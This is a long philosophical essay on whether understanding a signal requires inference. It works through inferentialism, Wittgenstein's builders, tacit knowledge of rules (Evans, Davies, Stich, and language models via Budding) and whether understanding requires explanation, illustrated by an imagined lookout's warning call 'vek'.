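Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, grants that nothing can stand in an inferential relation unless it also represents something. He claims only that we can explain representation by describing how people reason. He holds that inferences between sentences fix the meaning of "and" but not of "red", because it is essential to "red" that people apply it to red things they see. His own view, which he calls strong inferentialism, therefore includes links to perception and action. In his example, members of an imaginary culture associate white with death and shun white things when they see them. Brandom counts the connection between seeing and shunning as inferential "in the broad sense", although neither is a sentence.

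Fodor and Lepore say they don't understand what it means to "start with" one thing in explaining another, unless the second really depends on the first. If the contents of sentences depend on the contents of words, they think it matters little which a philosopher describes first.

Brandom thinks there are two possible answers to the question of which inferences matter. Sellars's answer is that they are the ones that would still be good if circumstances were different. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at 1083.4°C, so this inference belongs to the concept of copper. But even if every coin in my pocket is copper, a nickel wouldn't be copper if I put it there, so the inference from being a coin in my pocket to being copper doesn't count. Brandom accepts the surprising result that scientists change their concepts whenever they discover a law of nature.

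Fodor and Lepore reject this result. They say that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water, not about a new substance that the discovery defined. They also give a counterexample to Sellars's test. We can infer from "The train is scheduled to arrive at 6:00" that the train would have arrived by now if it had been on time, but this inference is not part of the concept of a train.

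Brandom himself prefers the other answer, from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that all the inferences count. This seems to imply that nobody could understand a concept without mastering every inference involving it, but Brandom distinguishes what a person understands of a concept from what she commits herself to by using it. A player can make a move in a game without knowing everything it commits her to. Similarly, when I call something copper, I commit myself to its melting at 1084°C, even if I don't know its melting point. I can therefore use the concept without having mastered all its inferences.

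If all the inferences count toward a word's meaning, and no two people accept quite the same ones, it seems that no two people mean the same thing by a word. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus, and on this view someone who disagrees today might not be talking about the same thing. Brandom replies that they can refer to the same things while saying different things about them. He also thinks of mutual understanding as a skill. Suppose a hunter mistakes a horse for a deer. If I understand him, I can predict that he will try to shoot it because he thinks it is a deer, and that if he succeeds he will have shot a horse. We keep track of both points of view, as Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers share a dance while making different steps.

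Brandom also suggests that "electron" has a similar inferential role for him and for Rutherford, since both say it when they see lightning and both avoid bare high-voltage metal. Fodor and Lepore answer that nobody has explained what it is for meanings to be similar or the same. They also doubt that Brandom can use words like "avoid" here, since avoiding something already involves having it in mind.

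Fodor and Lepore and Brandom disagree, lastly, about how we understand new sentences. Fodor and Lepore argue that practical abilities don't combine the way meanings do, since a person may be able to recognise pets and recognise fish without being able to recognise pet fish. Brandom replies that we can start with whole sentences, find the parts they share, and recombine those parts into new sentences. He concedes that this won't yield every good inference. For example, we can infer that an apple is red from its being a ripe Macintosh, but not from its being ripe or from its being a Macintosh alone. He thinks this is just a fact about languages. Fodor and Lepore object that we have to look at apples to find out whether they are red, but not to find out what "apples are red" means.

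The idea that using a concept makes us answerable for consequences we may not know does answer the joke about God, but it doesn't help much with the lookout. It explains what she is answerable for when she calls "vek", but the question is what she understands. A child who calls something copper may be answerable for what that implies about its melting point while having almost no idea what copper is.

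Fodor and Lepore agree that a person can make a sound in the presence of a thing without thinking of it, so they can't credit the lookout with a thought about cold just because she calls at the right time. But in these two papers they don't say what else would show that she is thinking about the cold rather than the mist in the valley or her own goose pimples. They raise serious problems for the view that inference is the source of meaning, but they don't yet give us a reason to say that a lookout who infers nothing understands her signal.

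### Inference without logical words

Late in his career, Sellars accepted that animals can infer fire from smoke, as part of a larger account of how they represent the world. He gave the account in a 1980 lecture and published it the next year in *Mental events*. O'Shea's *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation* quotes passages in which Sellars (1981) says that a state of an organism represents something only if it belongs to a system of dispositions by which the organism maps its environment. Natural selection can produce such map-makers, as it did with bees. Sellars even calls the idea of awareness before language "perfectly intelligible".

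Sellars called a system "Aristotelian," after the founder of logic, if it can reason from an explicit principle. He called a system "Humean," after the philosopher who explained much of thought by association, if it simply moves from the thought of smoke to the thought of fire.

Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, explain how a reliable responder could become an animal of the Humean kind. At first it goes into one state when it meets a landmark and another when it needs food. These states represent nothing until they also lead to one another and to action. When the animal is hungry and sees the landmark, it heads for a certain bush, looks for berries there and eats them. Koons and Sachs think we can then say that it represents the berries as edible and as within reach of the landmark. On their account, a prairie dog's warning call likewise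 represents an intruder as a threat, because prairie dogs make the call when a predator approaches and take cover when they hear it.

Sellars had earlier imagined a robot that moves about, records what it detects on a tape, and, after several flashes of lightning followed by thunder, prints the rule that thunder follows lightning. If lightning later comes without thunder, the robot cancels the rule. Sellars said that the marks on the tape work as a map only because of how the rest of the robot adds to them, scans them and responds to them.

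By this standard, the lookout on her way to the hives is making a Humean inference. She doesn't need the word "if" to go from "vek" to cold bees to sacking, or the word "not" to treat the warming call as ruling out "vek". Koons and Sachs cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks animals can exclude one possibility in favour of another by a procedure they never represent to themselves.

Philosophers influenced by Sellars disagree about how much of his account to keep. In *Self, Language, and World* (O'Shea and Rubenstein 2010), O'Shea describes a left wing, including Brandom and McDowell, that wants Sellars's account of reasons without his account of nonconceptual representation, and a right wing, including Ruth Millikan, that has developed the account of representation. According to Akagi, Brandom likes to say that Sellars was past his "mature" phase by 1979.

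The two wings could agree about what animals do and still differ over how important correction is. Koons and Sachs give the example of a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, finds it foul and avoids monarchs afterwards. The bad taste corrects the bird, but other birds don't reproach it. People also correct one another, and they can argue about whether an inference was good because they have words for talking about inferences. The lookout falls between these cases. She tells the novice he is wrong before any frost has proved it, but she can't discuss the rule with him.

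### Showing instead of saying

Brandom might reply that the lookout's connection between "vek" and the bees is only implicit and can't serve as a reason until she makes it explicit. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that animals can make things explicit without language. He uses the philosopher Andy Clark's definition, on which information is more explicit the more easily its owner can get at it and the more ways she can use it. Nelson finds both features in animal communication, and discusses gestures, teaching and play. The lookout would satisfy this definition if she took the novice up the hill at dusk, held his bare arm out in the wind and called "vek".

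The argument depends heavily on Clark's definition. If being explicit partly means being available for many uses, then anyone who uses a signal flexibly has made it explicit to some degree. Brandom can reply that he meant putting something into the form of a claim, which other people can challenge. Nelson therefore also argues that animals can take on commitments. A chimpanzee gives a pant grunt to submit to a higher-ranking chimpanzee. In Nelson's account, the grunt shows the others where the animal places itself in the hierarchy, they can draw conclusions from it and hold the animal responsible for it, and failing to grunt also commits the animal.

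This is closer to what Brandom requires, though he could ask whether the other chimpanzees treat a false grunt as a mistake or just respond to it with aggression. The same question arose about the lookout's cross noise at the novice. It would help to know whether the lookout accepts correction too, for example by taking back a "vek" when the novice shows her that she is standing downwind of an open ice house.

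### The builders

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* gives a well-known example of people whose words hardly seem to leave room for inference. In the passage, which Savickey quotes in *Let us imagine* (2015), a builder and his assistant have a language of four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls one out, and the assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks us to conceive of this as a complete language, and later suggests that it might be the whole language of a tribe. He also says it is easy to imagine a language consisting only of orders and reports in battle. The blog post *Rhees's builders* (2014) calls such claims bizarre, because we would have to imagine people who never talk about anything else.

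The post is named after Rush Rhees, a student and friend of Wittgenstein's, who doubted that the builders could be speaking at all. Hertzberg's *Rhees on the Unity of Language* explains that Rhees thought Wittgenstein neglected the difference between mastering a technique and learning to speak. Someone learning to speak learns to tell people things and gets a sense of how one remark bears on another. They can also mean what they say or deceive their listener, a difference that has no equivalent in a game. Hertzberg contrasts a dog that has learnt to signal when a bag contains narcotics with a child who has learnt to say "I'm thirsty". The dog's training has succeeded if it gives the signal whether it feels like it or not, whereas the child speaks of her own accord.

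Wittgenstein considered a similar complaint in a remark that Savickey quotes from *Zettel*, a collection of his notes. An objector says that Wittgenstein is tacitly assuming the builders to be like us, and that if he imagined them acting mechanically, he wouldn't count their calls as a language. Wittgenstein agrees that their life must be like ours in many respects. But he insists that their thinking may be rudimentary too, and that we can describe this "primitive thinking" by describing primitive behaviour, without supposing that a further process of thought accompanies their words.

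Much therefore depends on how we imagine the scene. Savickey notes that readers usually picture two men plodding about in silence, and compare them to trained animals or marionettes. She suggests that we could instead picture a building site so noisy that workers can hear only one-word calls. We would readily say that those builders understand "slab", but only because they have ordinary conversations outside work. We therefore can't tell from their case whether people whose whole language consisted of orders would understand them.

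If the four words really are the tribe's whole language, I doubt that the example settles anything by itself, because we don't know what the assistant does when there are no slabs left. He might stand still. But if he brings two blocks of the same thickness and lays them side by side, he seems to have grasped what the slab was for.

"Vek" is harder to classify than "slab". It might be a report that the air is cooling or an order to cover the beans, and the prairie dog's call seems to be both a report and an order. The lookout's treatment of the novice gives us some reason to call "vek" a report. If it were just an order, a novice who called it in warm air would have given a pointless order but said nothing false. Rhees's remark about deceit suggests another way to find out. Suppose the lookout wants the harvest in before a festival, and calls "vek" on a mild afternoon to hurry the farmers.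 She can do this on purpose only if she knows how they will take the call.

### Inference in practice or finer discrimination?

The lookout who covers the hives presents a dilemma for the inferentialist, who can say either that she is already making inferences in practice or that she is only discriminating more finely than the iron does.

If Brandom says that she is inferring, he can agree that she understands "vek", but he has to keep the word "inference" from covering too much. He counts the link between seeing white things and shunning them as inferential in his broad sense, but a thermostat also links cold with lighting the furnace. Brandom would presumably answer that people who shun white things endorse the connection by using their word for white, while the thermostat endorses nothing. He would then need to explain how someone with no word for "if" shows that she endorses a connection.

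If he says she is only discriminating, he has to explain how she knew what to do about the hives and what inference would add. The lookout who concludes that the milk will keep also responds to "vek", by leaving the milk out. Calling one response a conclusion and the other a discrimination doesn't explain how they differ.

To escape a merely verbal dispute, he should name something that a lookout who infers can do and one who merely responds cannot. One candidate is combining the call with other information, as in Brandom's example of the ripe Macintosh. If the lookout hears "vek" on the day after the shearing, does she bring in the sheep, which she would otherwise have left on the hill? Another is taking things back. Suppose the novice admits that his "vek" was a joke. A lookout who had drawn conclusions from it would put the blankets away, uncover the beans and stop expecting the milk to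 keep. One who had merely responded to the sound would leave everything as it was. (Stephen Stich and Gareth Evans used a similar idea to distinguish beliefs from states that are cut off from the rest of a person's thinking.)

His opponent has to describe a lookout who fails these tests but whose behaviour includes something we can explain only by saying that she understands "vek". Covering the hives doesn't qualify, because she had to combine the call with what she knew about bees. The same seems true of any new use she finds for the call, since she has to connect it with a new need. So a lookout flexible enough to make the original argument convincing also seems to be making inferences, at least of Sellars's Humean kind. Fodor and Lepore could instead describe a lookout who has the cold in mind and does nothing about it, but they would then need some other evidence that she has it in mind.

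If the two sides agree about which tests the lookout passes, an argument over whether to call what she does "inference" would be only about the word. They have a real disagreement if one side expects the abilities to occur together and the other expects to find one without the other. For example, an animal might keep finding new uses for an alarm call but never undo what it has done when the alarm proves false.

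## What separates tacit knowledge of a rule from behaviour that merely fits it?

The lookout calls "vek" when the air cools quickly, but she has never stated a rule for doing so. She may know the rule tacitly, or her calls may only fit it. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, explained the difference with a story about Danish schoolboys. Suppose that an old-fashioned grammar of English, based on Latin, and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen allow the same sentences. Boys at one school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what all the boys and native speakers of English say, but each guides only the boys who learnt it, and neither guides the native speakers.

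For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it accurately describes that behaviour, as the law of falling bodies describes a dropped stone. A rule that guides behaviour is a cause of it, and he held that a rule guides a person only if she knows it and can state it. By this definition, no rule guides the lookout, and Polanyi's formula for balancing doesn't guide a cyclist who has never heard of it.

Quine was arguing against the American linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that a grammar can guide speakers who are unable to state it. Quine agreed that speakers must have some habit of building sentences from parts, since nobody could learn an unlimited number of sentences one by one. He doubted that they unconsciously follow one rather than the other of two grammars that allow the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Speakers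 will accept the sentence either way, so their acceptance is no evidence for either division. Asking them what the real parts are doesn't help, because linguists don't yet know what would make an answer correct.

Quine saw no need to suppose that speakers use the simplest grammar. If every alternative were hopelessly complicated, he argued, linguists could go on choosing the simplest grammar that fits, as they always had, and the claim that speakers have it in mind would add nothing. He left open whether evidence could decide between equivalent grammars, but asked linguists to say what that evidence would be. He suggested that it might lie in the transformations or inferences that speakers are disposed to accept. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, but disagrees with it.

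### A language with a hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a kind of evidence for tacit knowledge of a rule. He imagined a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. If "a" names John and "F" applies to bald things, "Fa" means that John is bald.

Consider a language with 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. We can give the sentences' meanings in a list of 100 separate entries, or in 21 clauses: ten for what the names stand for, ten for what the predicates apply to, and one for how to combine them. Both fit a speaker who understands the whole language. The question is whether anything about her could make the 21 clauses a better account of what she knows.

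According to *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986), Evans answered by treating tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" names John if, when she hears "a" with a predicate she understands, she is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Evans defined tacit knowledge of a predicate in a matching way. By a disposition he meant an actual state of the speaker that causes her judgments, not just a regularity in them. Someone who had learnt the list would have 100 such states. Someone who had learnt the words would have twenty, two of which would be involved in her response to any one sentence, and each would be involved in her responses to ten sentences.

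These two speakers learn differently. Suppose we teach each of them the ten sentences that contain "a" and the nine others that contain "F", which together include every word in the language. The speaker with one state per word can then understand the other 81 sentences without further lessons, while the speaker with the list has to learn them one at a time.

They also forget differently. If an injury destroys the state for "a", the speaker who has one state per word loses the ten sentences containing that word and keeps the other ninety. The speaker with the list could lose the same ten, but if she lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would all share a word is about one in 865 billion.

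Another test is how the two speakers respond to correction. Suppose both have always taken "a" to name John, and someone tells them that "Fa" means that John's brother is bald. If one speaker revises a state that underlies her understanding of "a", she will understand all ten sentences containing "a" differently. The speaker with the list will correct only the entry for "Fa", unless she works out what else must be wrong.

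This evidence meets Quine's demand for more than a record of which sentences a speaker accepts, and the speaker doesn't have to state anything. Evans thought that a good enough account of her brain would settle whether she tacitly knows a rule. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because scientists would choose between accounts of her brain by seeing which one explained how she learns and forgets.

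Wright also doubts that the evidence supports the 21 clauses. We could keep the list and add a causal claim, such as that a single state of the speaker's brain is involved whenever she understands a sentence containing "a". This would predict the same learning and forgetting without a clause that "a" names John. A defender of Evans can answer that the state plays the same role in all ten sentences, making them about John, and that the clause is shorthand for this. But this answer goes beyond the evidence from learning and forgetting, which shows only that the ten sentences depend on a common state.

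The number of states is a problem too, because Evans counted 20 although the theory has 21 clauses. His definitions already assume that a speaker who knows a name and a predicate will combine them correctly, so the clause about combination has nothing left to describe. Yet without that clause, the theory wouldn't yield the meaning of a single sentence. Wright also complains that Evans defines knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates, and knowledge of predicates in terms of knowledge of names. He admits that this matches our ordinary idea of understanding a word. But he worries that we should be able to work out from a proper description of a disposition when it will show itself, and with Evans's descriptions we can do this only if we already understand what it is to know the other kind of word.

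Wright suggests starting instead from how we would explain how pigeons find their way home. We would write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and gives the direction to fly, then investigate whether pigeons work like that. Nobody would say that a pigeon believes the program, and the bird would not need a separate state for each line of it. Wright concedes that his proposal depends on the idea of a system "embodying" information, which philosophers have yet to make clear.

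### Three conditions

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into conditions that machines as well as people might meet. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the version Davies published in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge, such as that of a computer program that looks up rules in a database, and mere conformity to a rule. A system's behaviour can conform to a rule whatever is going on inside it, but tacit knowledge, for Davies, requires the system's inner workings to have a particular structure.

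His condition of semantic description is that the system's inputs and outputs must represent something. A hillside that slips after three wet days doesn't meet it, because neither the rain nor the landslide represents anything.

The main condition for tacit knowledge of a rule is causal systematicity, which requires one mechanism inside the system to be responsible for all the inputs and outputs that share a pattern. Davies calls such a mechanism a "causal common factor". Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, the same process is at work whenever a sentence about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris", however the sentence is worded. A network that had memorised every sentence separately might give the same answers without any such process.

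Davies also requires syntactic structure. "Syntactic" here refers to the inputs' physical form, not grammar. Inputs with related meanings must share some physical property that triggers their common mechanism. In Evans's language, every sentence about John contains the mark "a". Suppose a spy replaced the sentences with random code numbers, so that 37 meant that John is bald and 82 meant that he is happy. Nothing in the form of 37 and 82 would show that both are about John, so the spy's colleagues would have to learn the code as a list.

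Budding explains that experimenters can interfere with a system to look for a common factor behind its answers. Altering a mechanism that handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower should change the answers to all those sentences, whereas altering one memorised sentence should change only the answer to that sentence. New test cases are less useful here. A cold front at noon can show whether a model is tracking temperature or the time of day, but no test case can distinguish a rule from a list that gives the same answer in every case.

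### A table or a subtraction

Suppose the village replaces its lookout with a box. The box registers the temperature an hour ago and the temperature now, each as a whole number of degrees from 0 to 9, and lights a lamp if the temperature has fallen by three degrees or more. The lamp should light for 28 of the 100 possible pairs of readings.

An engineer could build the box to look up each answer in a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of readings. Or she could build it to subtract the current reading from the earlier one and compare the result with three. Both boxes would give the same answers for all 100 pairs, because whoever filled in the table did the subtractions in advance, so nobody could tell from the outside which one she had built.

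Damage shows the difference between the two boxes. If the entry for a fall from 8 degrees to 4 is wiped, the box with the table will stay dark for that pair and still respond correctly to the other 99. The subtracting box has no part that serves this pair alone. If a fault makes its lamp light only for falls of at least four degrees, it will miss all seven falls of exactly three degrees (9 to 6, 8 to 5, and so on down to 3 to 0) and nothing else. Producing the same mistakes in the table would require changing seven entries. If the part that subtracts fails completely, the box can no longer compare any two readings.

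The pattern of damage can be misleading, though. If the engineer wrote the table on paper with a row for each earlier reading, spilt tea might ruin the whole row for 8 degrees. The lamp would then stay dark for all six falls from 8 degrees that should light it, as if a single part controlled them. We could test for a shared part by changing one entry in the row and seeing whether the others change too. If the lamp failed for just the falls of exactly three degrees, that would be better evidence of a common mechanism, because their entries lie on a diagonal of the table and a spill is unlikely to ruin only those.

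A third box might store ten numbers, one for each earlier reading. For 8 degrees it would store 5, so the lamp should light if the temperature is now 5 or lower. If someone alters this number, the box can respond wrongly to several pairs of readings, all starting from 8. It has a common mechanism for all falls from 8 degrees, but not for all falls of three degrees. Davies's question therefore always concerns a particular pattern, and a system may be causally systematic with respect to one pattern but not another.

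The subtracting box seems to meet all three conditions for tacit knowledge of the rule about three-degree falls, while the box with the table only fits the rule. The subtracting box's readings stand for temperatures, at least for the people who use it. If it registers each temperature as a voltage, 8 degrees will have the same physical form whatever the other reading is. One part compares every pair of readings.

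The lookout's nervous system might resemble either box. If her elders trained her only on mild evenings and she still called correctly on her first freezing night, that would be some evidence that she had learnt the difference in temperature rather than a collection of cases. If a fever delayed her calls by about the same amount at every temperature, that would be better evidence.

### One use or many

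An engineer can easily build a subtracting box, but hardly anyone would say that it understands cold. Evans's argument explains why. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it afterwards, and we may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with this belief can also keep the food away from her family, eat a little every day to build up resistance, or eat enough to make herself sick and get out of an obligation. In Evans's phrase, her belief is "at the service of" many different projects, and which of them she carries out depends on what else she believes and wants. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. Wright adds that we might credit a rat with the belief if it left the food where a rival usually ate, or put some in the experimenter's tea.

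Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a word is more like the rat's state than the person's belief. A speaker who believes that "Fa" means that John is bald can use this belief to inform someone, to lie or to decide to keep quiet. Her state for "a" only leads her to form beliefs about what sentences containing "a" mean, so Evans didn't regard it as a kind of belief, even though he called it knowledge. Wright can think of nothing she might want that would lead her to use this state in another way.

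Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, made a similar distinction using examples from psychology. He called a state "subdoxastic" if it helps to cause a person's beliefs without being a belief itself. People can normally report their beliefs and become aware of them, but they can't do this with subdoxastic states. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to support almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states lead to only a few kinds of conclusion.

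Stich illustrates this with a grammatical rule, *r*. Suppose you believe that if *r* is a rule of your language, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that your brain uses *r* whenever you listen to someone. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A linguist who believed that *r* was a rule would draw that conclusion at once, even if she was wrong about *r*.

Stich's other examples come from vision. The psychologist Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewer's visual system must have registered the shift, but she could say only that some dots looked nearer. Telling her about the shift could make her *believe* it had happened, but almost certainly couldn't put her visual system into the state that registers it. In an experiment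 by E. H. Hess, men found a girl more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, and most couldn't say how it differed from the original. Stich thinks that if one of these men came to believe that her earlobes had been enlarged, he would still be unlikely to conclude that several of her features had been. He admits that this case is less clear than the others, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. He thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas a question about your mother's maiden name reminds you of one you already have.

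The lookout seems to have a state of this kind. Suppose a visitor offers a prize to anyone whose calls depend on a fall of three degrees. She won't claim it, even though her calls do. Whatever in her nervous system compares the temperatures affects when she calls, but not what she thinks about the prize.

Her *call* isn't isolated in this way. When she hears "vek", she throws sacking over the hives, leaves the milk out and tells the novice he is wrong. So she may understand "vek" while knowing the rule behind her own calls only tacitly. But tacit knowledge of the rule for making a call is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding the call. The subtracting box has the rule and understands nothing, while the old man who has lost the feeling in his skin can no longer make the call but still knows what follows from it.

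Tacit knowledge is real, even though it is less than belief. The box that uses a table and the box that subtracts differ whether or not anyone notices, and that difference explains which mistakes each will make when something goes wrong.

### In defence of tacit knowledge

Some philosophers don't accept that isolated states fall short of belief. Gilbert Harman argued that seeing how far away something is involves inference from retinal stimulation. Since the perceiver uses this stimulation in inference as people use beliefs, Harman thought there was some reason to count it as a belief. Stich agrees that there may be inference at this level, but he would rather give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference than count retinal stimulation as a belief. If he is right, inferentialists have to be careful, because a state may play a part in some inferences without being anything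 the person understands. Brandom could reply that on his account understanding requires a network of inferential connections with other claims, and that the person must be able to make these inferences herself.

John Campbell objected to Evans that even ordinary knowledge may have few uses. Someone who knows the plot of *Bleak House* may never find much to do with it. Wright answers that what matters is whether her behaviour would vary with her other beliefs and desires. It would, since she might tell a friend how the novel ends, or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it. A better defence is that isolation comes in degrees. Stich says only that subdoxastic states have a comparatively limited range of inferential connections, without saying how many a belief must have. Some states may be too well connected to resemble the rat's aversion and too isolated to count clearly as beliefs.

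Other defenders argue that speakers have better access to their linguistic knowledge than Stich's examples suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes Thomas Nagel's comparison with psychoanalysis, in which a patient may recognise that an interpretation expresses something he already felt. Nagel thought people can similarly recognise a grammatical rule "from the inside" when someone states it, and that this is a reason to say they knew it before. Stich doubted this would work for most of the rules linguists propose, because they are so technical. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers have rational access to facts and principles about meaning, so their knowledge of them is implicit rather than tacit. This view is more plausible for words than for syntax. Most people who know the word "bald"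 can explain fairly well what it means, but hardly anyone can state the rule that makes "the big red ball" sound better than "the red big ball".

Budding gives the most cautious defence, using the idea of tacit knowledge to explain how a system produces its behaviour and setting aside whether tacit knowledge deserves the name "knowledge". This avoids Stich's objection, but it also means that finding tacit knowledge in a system doesn't show that the system understands anything.

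### Why Davies excluded neural networks

Davies considered the neural networks of the 1980s, much smaller relatives of today's trained models. They consisted of simple units joined by weighted connections. In many of them, a word corresponded to a pattern of activity across many units, called a distributed representation, rather than to a single unit.

Davies argued that such networks lack syntactic structure, because the pattern for a word changes with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the one in "a cup of coffee". The inputs about coffee may therefore have no physical property in common. If they don't, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will handle all of them, and the network also fails the condition of causal systematicity.

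A network of this kind could be trained on the 100 pairs of temperatures until it lights the lamp correctly every time. Its pattern for "8 degrees an hour ago" might still vary with whether the temperature is now 4 degrees or 7. If so, by Davies's standard, the network would fit the subtraction rule without tacitly knowing it. He would not have raised this objection to a network that gave each reading its own unit, though he would still have asked whether a single mechanism compared the readings.

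The argument depends on the requirement that the inputs share exactly the same property. Two patterns for "coffee" may be very similar without being identical, and a mechanism that responds to one may respond to the other too. Budding argues that similarity is enough, and that language models can meet Davies's conditions once we relax this requirement.

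## Can one understand why something happens without being able to explain it?

A lookout who grasps that the air is cooling may not know why it cools quickly on some evenings and hardly at all on others. The ground loses heat to the sky, and on cloudy nights the clouds send some of it back. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, uses a cat on a mat to illustrate the difference between grasping that something is so and understanding why. You can be fully aware that the cat is there without knowing whether it likes the mat or somebody drugged it and left it there to recover.

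The two kinds of understanding may also differ in how much they depend on words. Understanding a warning call doesn't seem to require being able to describe it. But knowing why something happens seems to mean having an explanation, and explanations are things people give one another. A philosopher could therefore agree that the lookout understands "vek" but deny that she can understand why frost comes unless she can say why.

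### Lipton's four benefits

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argued in "Understanding Without Explanation", published posthumously in 2009, that understanding does not require an explanation. He identified understanding with the benefits an explanation brings rather than with the explanation itself. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, lists these benefits as knowledge of causes, of necessity, of possibility and of what unifies different cases. Khalifa compares explaining to burning lumber, which is only one way to get heat. Lipton tried to show that people can get each of the four benefits without an explanation.

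Lipton's example for causes is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it turns back for some weeks. Someone who turns the orrery's crank can watch the Earth overtake Mars on its smaller orbit, and see that this makes Mars appear to go backwards. She now knows the cause, though she may be unable to tell anyone what it is without the orrery. He held that she really understands but has no explanation, because an explanation has to represent its information explicitly.

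Lipton's example of understanding necessity without an explanation is Galileo's argument that heavy and light things fall at the same rate. If heavier things fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so weight makes no difference. According to Lipton, a person who follows this argument understands why the rate must be the same, but the argument doesn't explain why, because it only shows that the alternative is contradictory.

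In Lipton's example for possibility, a boxer has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round to a much weaker opponent, but the opponent knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky uppercut. Lipton thought that knowing about the agreement helps someone understand why the weaker man won, even if she never hears about the punch, because she knows he would have won anyway.

The last example comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists learn largely from solved problems. A student who has worked out how a ball rolls down one slope and up another may see that he can treat a pendulum in the same way, without being able to say what the two have in common. Lipton counted this as knowledge of what unifies the cases.

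Only the examples of the orrery and the student bear directly on whether we can understand something we can't put into words. Someone who follows Galileo's argument can repeat all of it, and someone who knows the fight was fixed can say so. Lipton claims that what they would say is not an explanation.

### Grasping an explanation one can't give

Strevens denies that anyone can understand why something happens without an explanation, yet he agrees with Lipton that the person with the orrery understands. He holds that a person scientifically understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions that fit together in the right way, for example as the steps of an argument. He thinks the person with the orrery grasps these propositions even though she can't communicate them, which only makes her "the wrong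 person for the job" of communicating them.

Someone can also state an explanation without grasping it. Strevens imagines a person who knows that Newton's laws are true, and knows from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If he doesn't see how they do, he doesn't understand why the planets obey Kepler's laws, although he could write the whole explanation on a blackboard. So being able to state an explanation isn't enough for understanding, and according to Strevens it isn't necessary either.

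Strevens and Lipton disagree about the orrery only over what to call the thing someone grasps from it, but they disagree substantively about the boxing match. Strevens says that someone who knows only about the agreement has the wrong explanation of the result and doesn't understand it. She may feel that she understands it, but creationists who think a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year also feel that they understand how the canyon formed. It seems more natural to say that she understands why the weaker man was *bound* to win, which is a different fact from his winning as he did.

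Strevens is less dismissive of Galileo's argument. The argument relies on our sense that tying two stones together with a rope doesn't change how they fall. If that sense captures part of the correct physical explanation, someone who follows the argument grasps that part implicitly. Otherwise, she only has the impression of understanding.

All this depends on what it means to grasp something, a question that Strevens called "perhaps the deepest" in philosophy and left open in 2013. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that we grasp a property to the extent that we can recognise its instances. On this account, the lookout can grasp cooling without being able to describe it, because the lookout can recognise it. Brandom would point out that his perfect tester for "gleeb" also recognises every instance. Strevens can answer that the tester understands nothing because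 it has no explanation of anything. But he must still either accept that the tester grasps what gleeb is or say how a person's recognition differs from the tester's.

### Explanation as the ideal

Khalifa accepts that Lipton's examples are cases of understanding without explanation, but he argues that explanation is still the ideal by which we measure understanding. He claims that whenever someone can understand something without an explanation, a correct and reasonably good explanation would provide all the same understanding and more. Someone who knew about both the agreement and the uppercut would understand the boxing result better than someone who knew only about the agreement. Galileo's argument rules out weight as a possible explanation of how fast things fall. Someone who knew the true explanation would have to be able to rule out weight too, or she would only have made a lucky guess.

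To answer the orrery example, Khalifa imagines three people who know that a switch starts and stops an oscillator. Dan can work the switch but has no words for what it does. Emily can work it and can say, "Flipping the switch causes the object to oscillate." Fred cannot speak, and says the same thing in sign language. Khalifa thinks that Lipton faces a dilemma. If explaining requires speech, Emily knows something that Dan doesn't, namely that a certain English sentence refers to the fact they both know. If it doesn't, Fred has explained the oscillation. So has Dan when he flips the switch to show a friend how it works, which means that he doesn't have understanding without explanation.

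The first half of the dilemma is weak, because Emily's extra knowledge is about English. If that knowledge improved her understanding of the oscillator, learning to say the sentence in Finnish would improve it further. Khalifa replies that we rightly doubt students who complain that their essays don't reflect the depth of their understanding. But a muddled essay usually suggests that the student hasn't worked the matter out, which is reason enough to doubt them even if writing well is no part of understanding.

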